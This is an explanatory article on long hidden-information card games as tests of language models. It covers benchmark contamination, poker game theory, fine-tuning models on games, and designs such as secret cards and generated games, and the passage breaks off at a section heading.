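# Long card games with hidden information as tests of language models

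## What these tests are and what problem they answer

Some evaluations of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have the model play a card game from start to finish. The model can't see some information, such as an opponent's hand or the order of the deck. One playthrough, meaning one complete play of the game or of the part being tested, can require hundreds of decisions. The score depends on whether the model won or how far it got.

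Several such tests appeared in 2026. In October, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen published results from SpireClimb, in which models play Slay the Spire and its sequel, video games about building a deck of cards and fighting with it. Leading models, which could barely beat the game some months earlier, now win more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced Epoch AI's second benchmark in July, which has models play the adventure game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly to see whether they improve. Mage-Bench has four models play together in Magic: The Gathering, a trading card game with more than thirty years of printed cards.

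All of this takes more time and money than asking a list of questions, but designers do it largely because such lists have a known weakness.

### Fixed questions and how they leak

The usual test of a language model is a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions with fixed correct answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, divide it into prompts, expected outputs and a rule for scoring the model's outputs against the expected ones. HumanEval, a set of programming problems that OpenAI introduced in 2021, is typical. Researchers usually publish benchmark questions online so that others can check the results, and developers train models on text from the internet. Test questions therefore end up in training data, sometimes with their answers. The presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's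 training data is called contamination.

Contamination is harmful because models can memorise answers and recall them rather than work them out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models only the opening of each problem in MATH-500, a popular set of 500 mathematics problems. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the open model Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing half of the question, which concerns the number 2^24, and solved it correctly. A sister model trained for mathematics, shown the first 60% of each problem, reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. On a benchmark newer than the model, these figures were 0% and 2%. Mathematical skill does not help a model guess the second half of a problem it has never seen, so recall is the only good explanation.

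Other signs of memory are harder to interpret. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the passages from reading-comprehension tests and asked the questions anyway. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, still answered 41% of the questions correctly on one of these tests, HotpotQA. This doesn't prove that the model had seen the test, because many of the questions concern facts it could have learned elsewhere.

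Besides exact copies of test questions, a training set may contain the same problems in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call these semantic duplicates. A semantic duplicate shares the logical core of a test item, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish it, and found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems they took from the programming-contest site CodeForces. Developers filter test questions out of their data mostly by looking for matching strings of text. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran the standard filters on the duplicates, no single filter removed more than 6.5%.

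A model that has trained on such material is drawing on practice, like a student who has worked through past papers, rather than quoting an answer. Practice helps with new questions of the same kind, which recalling an exact answer would not, but it may not help with other kinds.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how much leaked or familiar questions raise scores. They had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, and kept the new ones private. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the day showed almost no gap. Even a model with a large gap could have real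 ability. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The effect of near copies can be larger. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then trained the same models afresh with 500 of those examples replaced by semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. On the other half of MuSR, the models trained with the duplicates scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher. Two details weaken this result a little. The researchers duplicated each item at the rate they had estimated for real training data, but they duplicated 125 items at once, so the copies made up 5% of the training set. And for one of the three models, part of the gap arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse as training went on.

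*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) isolated recall by using multiple-choice programming tasks that reasoning could not solve. The right choice among four depended on an arbitrary private pairing of a key with a value, so a model that had not been trained on the pairings could only guess, and scored about 25%. Training on the pairings raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. Much of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks or changed their structure, which suggests that paraphrasing an old benchmark is a poor way to remove the advantage of having trained on it.

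Large developers have run into the same trouble. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix, was for a time the standard measure of programming ability. An audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) showed that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation because a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Many of these had grading tests that rejected correct work.

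Games could help with both problems. In August 2025 Google and the data-science site Kaggle launched Game Arena, a platform on which models play each other. Google's announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, raised the worry that models might be "just remembering answers they've already seen" and offered games as a test with an unambiguous result. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to write a marking scheme. Game Arena began with chess. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that it added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf in February 2026 because people seldom have all the facts when they make real decisions.

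### The vocabulary of hidden-information games

Hidden information means facts that affect a game but that a player cannot see, such as an opponent's hand or the order of the deck. Chess has none, because both players see the whole board. Hidden information is different from luck, which comes from chance events that no player controls, such as a shuffle or a dice roll. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a software collection for research on games, treats chance as an extra player who acts with fixed probabilities. Backgammon has chance events but no hidden information. Most card games have both, because the shuffle is random and players cannot see the order it produces.

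In a game with hidden information, an information set is all the game states that look the same to the player who must act. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, explains it with poker, where the opponent's private cards are unknown. By the last round of betting in two-player Texas hold'em, a player has seen seven cards, and the opponent may hold any of the 990 pairs that the other 45 cards allow. All 990 cases belong to the same information set, so the player faces a single decision.

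A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every situation a player can face. Johanson points out that it can depend only on the information set. A policy can include "bet half the time with a weak hand" but not "bet if the opponent's cards are worse", because the player can't see the opponent's cards.

Long card games add a long horizon, because the result depends on many decisions and early ones help or hurt the player much later. A card added to a deck in the first ten minutes may determine whether the player wins a fight two hours later.

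Two pieces of software turn a game into a test. The game engine holds the true state of the game, enforces the rules and deals the cards. The harness connects the engine to the model. It shows the game to the model as text, passes the model's moves back to the engine, and manages whatever memory and tools the model has. Usage of the term "harness" varies, and Google's definition includes enforcing the rules. In Mage-Bench the two are separate. The engine is an existing program called XMage, which enforces the rules of Magic, and Mage-Bench adds a harness through which the models see the game and choose among legal actions.

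### One turn, step by step

An invented game shows how the parts work together. The deck has ten cards, numbered 1 to 10. Two players get three cards each, and the other four form a face-down stock. One player leads a card, the other plays any card from their hand, and the higher card wins the trick. The winner then draws one card from the stock, followed by the loser, until the stock runs out. The winner of each trick leads the next. After five tricks the cards are gone, and whoever has won more tricks wins the game.

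Before play starts, the engine shuffles the deck using a seed, a number that fixes all the random events of a game, so the tester can deal the same game again. Suppose the model gets 3, 6 and 9. The opponent gets 1, 5 and 10, and leads the 5. The stock, from the top, is 4, 8, 2, 7. The engine records all of this.

The harness now writes out what the model may see: its own hand of 3, 6 and 9, the 5 on the table, the number of cards left in the opponent's hand (two) and in the stock (four), and the three legal moves. It leaves out the opponent's hand and the order of the stock. The model therefore doesn't know where six cards are: 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 10. Any two of them may be in the opponent's hand, which gives 15 possibilities, and the other four may be in the stock in any of 24 orders. The information set therefore holds 15 × 24 = 360 game states, and the model must choose one card without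 knowing which of them it is in.

Playing the 3 gives the trick away. The 6 and the 9 both win it, but the 9 is worth keeping, since only the 10 can beat it later. The model writes some reasoning and ends with a move, the 6. The harness picks the move out of the text and hands it to the engine, which checks that it is legal. (Had the model named the 7, which it does not hold, the engine would have rejected the move, and the harness would have needed some rule for what happens next.)

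The engine then updates the true state by crediting the trick to the model, moving the 4 from the stock to the model's hand and the 8 to the opponent's, and leaving 2 and 7 in the stock. The harness tells the model only that it won the trick and drew a 4, that the opponent drew a card, that two cards remain in the stock, and that it is to lead from 3, 4 and 9. Five cards are now hidden from the model, three of them in the opponent's hand, and there are only 20 possible arrangements. The model now has more information about the hidden cards, though it has seen none of them, and the loop repeats.

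Even here, a mistake may not matter until later. If the model had played the 9 on the first trick, it would still have won that trick, but it would have lacked a high card when it needed one near the end. A language model also retains nothing between calls, so it has only the text it receives each time. If the harness leaves the first trick out of its next message, nothing in the model's input will show that the 5 and the 6 are gone.

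The tests in use follow the same loop with much larger games. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a chess variant in which each player can secretly change which piece counts as the king. The program logs every change, shows the model which of its own pieces is the king but never which of the opponent's is, and receives a move from the model each turn. Because the log is exact, Joshi could later compare the model's beliefs about the hidden piece with where it was.

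### The claim to be tested

Joshi also gives the usual reason for moving from question lists to competitive games, which is that in a game "correctness cannot be memorized from a static answer key". For cards, the claim is that a freshly dealt game has no answer key to leak. In the invented game, the 6 was a good card to play against a 5, given that hand and stock. A new seed deals a new hand, so a memorized answer of "play the 6" is useless.

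Dealing new cards plausibly prevents a model from recalling an exact game, but it does less to rule out familiarity with the kind of game. AlRashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) object in *Cards Against Contamination* that most two-player game benchmarks use popular games such as chess, whose best strategies are widely available online. They keep the cards in their own test secret for that reason. In the MuSR experiment, practice on the same kind of problem raised scores by about ten points on the half of the problems that the researchers did not duplicate. A new deal of a well-known game resembles that half, because the instance is new but the kind of problem is familiar.

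The first question is whether the claim holds, and for how much of what a player needs to know. The second is what a score measures, since the harness, the luck of the deal and the strength of the opponent affect it as well as the model's skill. The third is whether we can compare the scores of two models that played different games, or the same game under different conditions.

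## Why there is no answer key to recall, and what can still be learned in advance

### Counting the positions

The case against memorisation starts with a count. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then go face up on the table, three at once (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), and the players bet before the flop and after each of these steps. The first player can hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards and the second player any of the 1,225 pairs that remain, so there are 1,624,350 ways to deal the private hands. The 48 cards left over allow 1,712,304 sets of five shared cards, which brings the total to about 2.8 trillion deals before anyone has bet. (Johanson gives 55.6 trillion, twenty times as many, because he counts the same five shared cards as different deals when they fall in different rounds.)

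Betting makes the number much larger. Even in limit hold'em, which fixes the size of every bet and caps the number of raises, Johanson counts about 319 trillion information sets. In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any whole number of dollars up to everything they have, and the largest version he measured has about 6.4 × 10^161 information sets, too many for any training set to hold an answer for each.

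These totals overstate how many meaningfully different situations a player can face, partly because some positions are equivalent. Before the flop, the ace and king of hearts play exactly like the ace and king of spades, and merging all such cases cuts limit hold'em from 319 trillion information sets to 13.8 trillion. The no-limit total is also inflated by the number of bet sizes allowed. In 2009 the Annual Computer Poker Competition used forced opening bets of $1 and $2 and gave each player $400, and that game has about 10^48 information sets. The next year's competition multiplied all these amounts by fifty but still let players bet in single dollars, so the count rose to 10^161. Johanson remarks that a player with $20,000 gains little from being able to tell a $101 bet from a $99 one.

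A game can also have a large number of states without hidden information. By Johanson's figures, chess has about 10^47 game states and limit hold'em about 3 × 10^17, so if only size mattered, chess would be much harder to memorise.

### When a position has no single right answer

Hidden information creates a different problem for an answer key, because the best move can depend on how the opponent has bet as well as on the visible cards. In chess, the board is enough to determine the best move, apart from a few details such as whether the king has moved. In poker, suppose a player holds a pair of queens and sees the same flop twice. The first time, the opponent raised before the flop, and the second time, the opponent only called (matched the previous bet). The raise and the call make different opposing hands likely, so the best move may differ even though the visible cards are identical.

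Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) point out in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that a position in the middle of a game with hidden information doesn't have a unique value. Its value depends not only on the cards but also on the opponent's policy, which determines the hands they would have played this way.

The best policy is often also partly random. In *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues give the example of a player who bets everything only when holding two aces, the best starting hand. An observant opponent will fold (give up the hand) against that bet unless they have aces too, so the aces win very little. The player does better by sometimes betting everything with other hands and sometimes holding back with aces. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own, and in poker an equilibrium generally includes random choices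 of this kind.

The right probabilities can be hard to guess because they depend on the opponent's incentives. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests models on a two-player game in which each player has two options and one player's prize for a particular outcome varies from game to game. In equilibrium, that player should choose each option half the time regardless of the prize's size, while the opponent's probabilities change with it.

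A fixed answer key is hard to write for these games. When Zhuang and colleagues built a question set from poker positions, they kept only those where the recommended policy was to take one action more than half the time. This excluded closely balanced decisions, where marking an answer right or wrong would mean little.

### A counterexample: Kuhn poker

A game with hidden information can still be memorised. In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a complete solution to a three-card game, now called Kuhn poker, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. The cards are a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which means passing without betting. If the first player checks, the second player can bet or check. If both check, the higher card wins the pot. A player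 who faces a bet either folds or calls, and after a call the higher card wins. Nobody can raise.

Each player holds one of three possible cards and can face two situations. The first player acts at the start, and again if they check and the second player bets. The second player acts after either a check or a bet. That makes six information sets for each player and twelve in all.

Most of the twelve decisions are easy. A player facing a bet should always call with the king and never with the jack. Betting with the queen gains nothing, since only the king will call. The second player has only two difficult decisions: whether to bluff with the jack after a check, and whether to call a bet with the queen. In equilibrium, the player does each one time in three.

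A short calculation shows how often to bluff. Suppose the first player checks with the queen and the second player bets. The second player has either the king, which they always bet, or the jack, which they bet with probability *b*. If the first player folds, they lose one chip. If they call, they win two chips against the jack and lose two against the king, which averages (2*b* − 2)/(1 + *b*). This equals −1, the same as folding, when *b* is 1/3. The first player could do better by always calling if the second player bluffed more often than this, or by always folding if the second player bluffed less often.

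The first player has a range of solutions. They can bet the jack with any probability α from 0 to 1/3, as long as they bet the king three times as often and call with the queen with probability α + 1/3. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses this solution as a reference opponent for a poker program and prints all of it in two small tables.

The simplest case is α = 0, where the first player always starts with a check. The six possible deals are equally likely and turn out as follows.

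| First player | Second player | Play | First player's average result (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | Second player bets, first player folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Second player bluffs 1/3 of the time, first player calls 1/3 of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | Second player bets, first player calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | Second player bluffs 1/3 of the time, first player calls | +4/3 |
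| King | Queen | Both check | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the value of the game to the first player. Every other permitted α gives the same value.

Kuhn poker has a hidden card, random bluffs and at least one position with no single right move, but a student could still learn the solution in a few minutes. A language model wouldn't have to work the solution out, because it could recall it from any of the many texts that repeat it. The model would still have to make the random choices in the right proportions, and *GENSTRAT* (2026) found no model that did this on a set of solved games.

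Direct evidence of this kind of recall comes from even simpler games, where both players choose at once and a table gives the payoffs. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) objects that tests of strategic reasoning tend to use famous examples such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose solutions appear repeatedly in training data. In one pattern it describes, models perform perfectly on the textbook games but much worse on newly generated payoff tables.

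A small change to the rules of Kuhn poker has a similar effect. If a bet costs one and a half chips instead of one, the calculation above gives a bluffing rate of 3/7, so a player who has memorised "one in three" now plays wrongly. This offers little protection against memorisation, because Kuhn's paper also covers other bet sizes and a model can memorise a formula as easily as a fraction. For a bet of *b* chips and an opening stake of *a*, with the bet less than twice the stake, the second player should bluff with probability *b*/(2*a* + *b*).

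### Memorising positions and learning a policy

The first part of full-sized hold'em is not much harder to memorise than Kuhn poker. Before the flop, the 1,326 possible private hands fall into only 169 classes: 13 pairs, 78 combinations of two different ranks in the same suit, and the same 78 in different suits. The program Cepheus plays two-player limit hold'em so close to perfectly that no one could detect the difference in a lifetime of games. Bowling and colleagues, who developed it, print two charts with one cell for each class, one for the dealer's first action and one for the reply to a raise. Some of what the charts show can be stated in a single sentence. For example, the dealer should hardly ever open with a call (Cepheus does so 0.06% of the time).

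This approach fails after the flop. Johanson counts 1,286,792 classes of private and shared cards on the flop, 55 million on the turn and 2.4 billion on the river, and in each of them the player must also account for the betting so far. Storing a complete policy for limit hold'em at one byte per action would take 33 terabytes. A language model with eight billion parameters, a size that researchers often train on games, takes up about 16 gigabytes in its usual format, so it could not hold the table even if it had been trained on all of it.

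A language model may well have room for a good approximation of the answer key. A player who has learned a policy can handle positions they have never met, because the policy groups positions by what matters in them. Zhuang and colleagues observe that a flop of king, seven and two in three different suits calls for much the same play as king, seven and four, or ace, eight and three. Poker programs relied on this kind of grouping for years before Cepheus. One of them, Hyperborean 2011, lost to Cepheus by only about 8 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand. An opponent who knew exactly how Hyperborean played could have won 106 thousandths, so the approximation had real weaknesses, but an opponent playing the equilibrium barely profited from them.

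Solutions to old games can help with new ones. In *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, Ganzfried (2021) solved 100,000 random games with two players and two choices each, where payoffs ran from −1 to 1. For each of 10,000 new games, he then found the most similar solved game and used its solution unchanged. Against the best possible opponent, these borrowed solutions did only 0.0077 worse on average than perfect play. Results were erratic when he had few solved games to draw on, with an average loss of 0.0129 for two games and 0.159 for twenty. Ganzfried takes this as a sign that his measure of similarity was crude. These games are much simpler than hold'em, but the result shows that a player can rely heavily on memory and still do well in new games.

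A model can also recall written advice, which is plentiful on the internet, including poker forums, rankings of Magic cards and strategy guides to Slay the Spire. It is less clear how much this advice helps. In a pilot experiment, *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) trained an open model on posts from the poker forum Two Plus Two. The model learned vocabulary and rules of thumb, but it did not reliably learn how to play a whole range of possible hands, which an equilibrium policy requires.

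Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, found that models did not always act on their own reasoning. The small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, a weak hand, but then raised. GPT-4o misjudged a king and a ten as weak and preferred to fold, although that hand wins about 60% of the time. All eight models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, lost to an equilibrium program at Leduc hold'em, a poker game played with a six-card deck. These losses are only weak evidence that the strongest models play badly, since GPT-4o and o4-mini each lost just 8 chips over 100 games.

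*PokerSkill* (2026) also reports that models explain poker fluently and play it badly, but it attributes the bad play to a failure to apply knowledge the models already have. It reports that models play at an expert level, without further training or a solver, when they get outside guidance at each decision. If that is right, models may have learned more from the forums and guides than their unaided play shows, and a harness that supplies the right hints could help them use it.

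### What training on a game can do

The more direct way to prepare a model is to train it on the game itself. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, did this with eight games. For seven, they had existing programs play many thousands of games, and for Riichi mahjong they downloaded games by expert humans. They kept only the winners' moves, discarded positions with a single legal move, and turned the rest into text prompts with the chosen move as the answer. This gave a million examples for each of the three most complex games and 400,000 for each of the others. They trained three open models of seven to nine billion parameters on single games, and then on a mixture of 3.1 million examples from all eight.

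The results for one of the models trained on the mixture, Llama 3.1 8B, were these:

| Game | Opponent | Measure | Llama before | Llama after | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou Dizhu | Rule-based program | Win rate | 0.155 | 0.870 | 0.180 |
| Guandan | Rule-based program | Share of rounds won | 0.000 | 0.661 | 0.019 |
| Riichi mahjong | Mortal, a strong program | Finishing place, from 0 (last) to 3 (first) | 0.08 | 1.38 | 0.25 |
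| Uno | Random moves | Reward | 0.120 | 0.164 | 0.072 |
| Gin rummy | Random moves | Reward | −0.463 | 0.186 | 0.405 |
| Leduc hold'em | Random moves | Reward | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.84 |
| Limit hold'em | Random moves | Reward | −0.04 | 2.77 | 0.60 |
| No-limit hold'em | Random moves | Reward | −2.10 | 6.02 | 2.73 |

The trained Llama outscored GPT-4o in every game except gin rummy, although GPT-4o, which had no special training, was a far more capable model in general. The mahjong result is perhaps the most impressive, since four equal players would average 1.5 each and Llama came close to that against a strong program. But that result rests on only 50 games, and the Guandan result on only 20. The poker scores are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because the programs that supplied the poker examples were not equilibrium solvers, and beating an opponent who moves at random doesn't require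 sound poker.

The scores in the table probably reflect two kinds of learning. Leduc hold'em has only 288 information sets, so 400,000 examples cover each one about 1,400 times on average. All three models, whether they trained on Leduc alone or on the mixture, finished with the same score of 1.24, as one would expect if each had copied its teacher's whole policy. Dou Dizhu has far too many positions for a million examples to cover, so the models must have learned something there that carried over to new positions.

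The models also learned some of the faults in their training data. In Dou Dizhu one player, the landlord, opposes two farmers, and the filter kept both farmers' moves whenever they won, even if one had played badly. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why the models did worse as farmers. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, won 86% of its games as landlord but 57% as farmer.

Zhuang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on six-player no-limit hold'em. Their static benchmark has 1,000 positions from before the flop and 10,000 from after it, with answers from poker solvers, which are programs that compute near-equilibrium play. They trained Llama 3 8B on 110,000 other positions labelled the same way, and the share of test positions where it gave the right action and bet size rose from 26% to 78%. GPT-4, the best model without this training, scored 54%. The trained model did almost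 as well after the flop (77%) as before it (80%). This matters because pre-flop play is the part that Zhuang and colleagues consider small enough to learn almost exhaustively.

Higher scores also went with better play, at least among versions of the same model. Zhuang and colleagues saved Llama at three stages of training and had the versions play each other at two-player poker for 50,000 hands per pairing. The higher-scoring version won every pairing, by 25 to 51 big blinds per hundred hands. Five is a good rate for a professional.

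Then the best version played 1,000 hands against GPT-4 and lost by 22 big blinds per hundred hands. Part of the reason was a move that poker players call donking, which means betting into an opponent who took the lead in the previous round. Solvers seldom do it, so it was rare in the training positions, but GPT-4 won every hand in which it donked. Luck alone could account for the overall result. Even in limit hold'em, where Bowling and colleagues put the standard deviation of a single hand at about five big blinds, the standard error over 1,000 hands would be about 16 big blinds per hundred, and no-limit results vary more. The run of losses after one unfamiliar move is harder to attribute to luck. Llama had learned to respond to good play, and GPT-4 played differently, which put Llama in situations it had not learned to handle.

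### Repeated deals and deliberate practice

New deals protect a test only if the model hasn't seen them before, and testers often reuse seeds for good reasons. Dai and colleagues played each match over 50 fixed seeds, then replayed the same 50 with the players' seats switched so that neither side benefited from better cards. If a developer could train on those 50 games, the model could learn where the hidden cards were. In the ten-card game described earlier, a model that recognised the deal would face one possible state instead of 360, though its opponent might still play differently the second time.

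Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, argues that a war game in which fog hides the enemy has no fixed solution to memorise, because the program is private, every match uses a new random map, and the opponent comes from a pool of 15 models. Ricci claims only that this removes the most direct form of contamination, and accepts that a capable model could still bring general game-playing heuristics. *Game Arena* (2026), the paper on Google and Kaggle's platform, relies on adding new games and variants to combat memorisation, which suggests that a new deal alone is not enough.

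Training a model on the game itself defeats all of these defences except changing the game. Both fine-tuning experiments show that such training works on small models with at most a few million examples. It can leave traces in a model's other abilities. After training on the eight games, the models in Wang and colleagues' study did markedly worse on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Further training on 68,000 mostly non-game examples restored some of that performance and left their play about as good as before. A developer could therefore train a model to score highly at Dou Dizhu without making it obviously worse at everything else.

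Practising a game before being tested on it is less clearly cheating than memorising the answers to a list of questions, because a model that has practised Dou Dizhu can play Dou Dizhu. But its score may not be evidence of general skill at planning or at reasoning about hidden cards. Wang and colleagues' study suggests that training on one game doesn't reliably improve play at others. Training on Guandan roughly tripled all three models' win rates at Dou Dizhu, which has similar rules, and training on one kind of poker helped with the other kinds. But training on Dou Dizhu left the models winning 1% of rounds or fewer at Guandan, and training on mahjong improved all three models' scores at gin rummy while lowering their win rates at Dou Dizhu.

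## How designers keep a game unfamiliar

A fresh deal does little to make a game unfamiliar to a model that has practised it, so designers who want to test something other than practice have to change more than the order of the deck. They have written new cards and kept them secret, built programs that invent whole games, made a famous game play out in unusual ways, and chosen games that few people have written about, though each approach still leaves the model something familiar to use.

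### Secret cards

TCG-Bench, a test by AlRashed and colleagues, is a two-player trading card game. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. On each turn, a player draws a card, plays a card and then attacks. Cards called champions stay on the table and keep attacking, spells have a single effect, and tricks react to events such as an opponent's attack. The game engine and a set of sample cards for experimenting are public, but the 30 cards that determine official scores are private.

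Designers keep the cards secret until the test begins, aiming to ensure that no model has seen the rules or card descriptions before. Every model then receives both before it plays, because it needs them to use the cards.

TCG-Bench is designed to withstand an attacker who can read the public engine, scrape the website and try to work out the cards from game logs, but who has no access to the team's storage. AlRashed and colleagues keep the cards on machines cut off from the network, limit who on the team can see them, and check what they publish. If they suspect a leak, they swap in a new set of cards and leave the engine unchanged.

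They expect scores to remain comparable after such a swap, but their own results give reason to doubt this. The open model Qwen3-235B won about 33% of its games with the private cards and about 19% with the public ones, against the same opponent and under the same rules. A replacement set could shift scores by as much, and testers would then have to rerun old models on the new cards to interpret new scores.

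The difficulty depends on the opponent, a simple program. For each legal move, it plays out the rest of the game several times with random moves, then picks the move that won most often. The program has no access to the model's hand, so the trial games give the model a copy of the program's own hand. Running more trial games makes the program a stronger player, so testers can raise the difficulty without writing new cards.

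| Trial games per legal move | Models' average win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% |
| 2 | 24.3% |
| 5 | 13.1% |
| 10 | 10.7% |
| 100 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

These averages come from 17 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and more than 50,000 games (the description of the set-up gives 42,750). AlRashed and colleagues conclude that the models played worse than a player who moves at random, but another of their results is hard to reconcile with this. When a model's answer doesn't follow the required format, the harness normally plays a random legal move. With a harness that looked for the intended move anywhere in the answer, Qwen3-235B's win rate against the two-trial opponent rose from about 20% to about 33%. If the model's own moves had been worse than random ones, using more of them should have lowered its win rate.

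Native speakers translated the rules and cards into Arabic to test the same skills in a second language. The Qwen models generally did worse in Arabic. The largest reported gap is for Qwen3-32B, which won 21.5% of its games in English and 11.2% in Arabic against the five-trial opponent. However, the full list of results gives 17.5% for both languages. The win rates for Qwen3-235B, 11.1% in English and 6.5% in Arabic, have no such conflict. Some of the difference comes from formatting rather than strategy, since Qwen3-32B followed the answer format 89% of the time in English and 77% in Arabic.

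Keeping the cards secret doesn't stop a developer from training on the game. AlRashed and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 2,000 game records from their simulation program, mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Its win rate against the five-trial opponent rose from 16% to 30%. They present this as a warning about famous games, but it also applies to TCG-Bench, because anyone can generate such records with the public engine and the sample cards. It is unclear how much of that practice would carry over to the secret cards.

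### Games from a generator

*GENSTRAT* replaces the whole game with a generated two-player betting game, from a family that includes Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. A seed determines both the rules and the deals. The generator draws a sequence of phases, such as betting rounds, auctions and chances to peek at a card, then sets the deck, the hand sizes, the scoring and the conditions that trigger special events. Each building block comes with its own rule text, which the program assembles into a rulebook.

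Many random combinations make poor games, so the generator plays each candidate 2,000 times with random moves. It rejects a candidate if, for example, one seat wins more than 65% of the decided games or the players average more than ten moves each. Only 2,000 of 12,351 candidates passed.

One game that passed uses eight cards, the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player has ten chips, pays three into the pot and gets three cards. After a round of betting, each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. Both then draw another card and can bet again. If either player holds a pair, both secretly choose between "press", "hold" and "bluff", and chips or cards change hands depending on what they chose. At the end the higher total wins, but a pair of jacks adds three points and each king subtracts three. The betting resembles poker, but a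 model has to work out for itself which hands are good.

The researchers chose 50 of the 2,000 games by repeatedly adding the one least like those already chosen. They then scored each game on five axes of complexity:

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations players meet in 3,000 randomly played deals |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions changes with the unseen cards and with later play |
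| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison changes from one opponent to another |
| Private information | How much a player loses by ignoring its own cards when it plans |
| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing an action close to the best one, such as a slightly larger bet |

All the measurements come from simple programs, so language models' results don't affect them. The measurements' names can be misleading, since a game with high temporal contingency doesn't necessarily reward planning. The researchers point out that a one-move game of guessing a hidden coin would get the maximum score on this measure.

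Twelve models then played 40,412 matches of one deal each, and each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats. Models had no memory of earlier deals. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the average model, followed by GPT-5.4 at 0.64 and two Gemini models at 0.63, but the margins of error overlap. The open model Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 below average. The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips on all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight hardest. Part of that increase comes from the higher stakes in the hard games, and after correcting for this the gap grew by about a third. The researchers used the models' results to decide which games counted as hard, but the gap was nearly the same, at 5.2, on the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, which were chosen without using any results.

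In one three-card game, the rules reveal who holds the queen. In their written reasoning, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both derived the equilibrium, in which a player with the jack should bluff with probability 9/13, rather than 1/3 as in Kuhn poker. GPT-6 Astra then bluffed against Llama and lost six chips on each bluff, because Llama called every time.

A model is very unlikely to have memorised the solution to a newly drawn game. *GENSTRAT* doesn't try to exclude general strategic knowledge, because that is what it sets out to measure. Training on thousands of games from the same generator is harder to exclude. A model trained this way would face new rules in the test but would already have practised with their building blocks. There is no sign that this had happened by the time of the tournament. The researchers used each model's results on the original 50 games to predict its strength on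 ten newly drawn ones, and the predicted and actual rankings agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.96). A model that ranked highly because it had memorised the 50 games should have ranked lower on the new ones.

New games also contain mistakes that players of an old game would have found long ago. Checks found omissions or errors in 34 of the 50 rulebooks, and one bug in the engine affected about 1% of matches. Both players in a match read the same rulebook, so most of the effect of these errors cancelled out. No model moved more than one rank when the researchers reran matches with corrected text and code.

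A designer can also leave some rules for players to discover. In Poisoner, one of the games in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), the player must infer taste restrictions from which dishes the game accepts or rejects, then apply them to new menus. Changing the menu stops a model from repeating an earlier answer, but the restrictions stay the same, so a published solution would help with every menu.

### A famous game with forced openings

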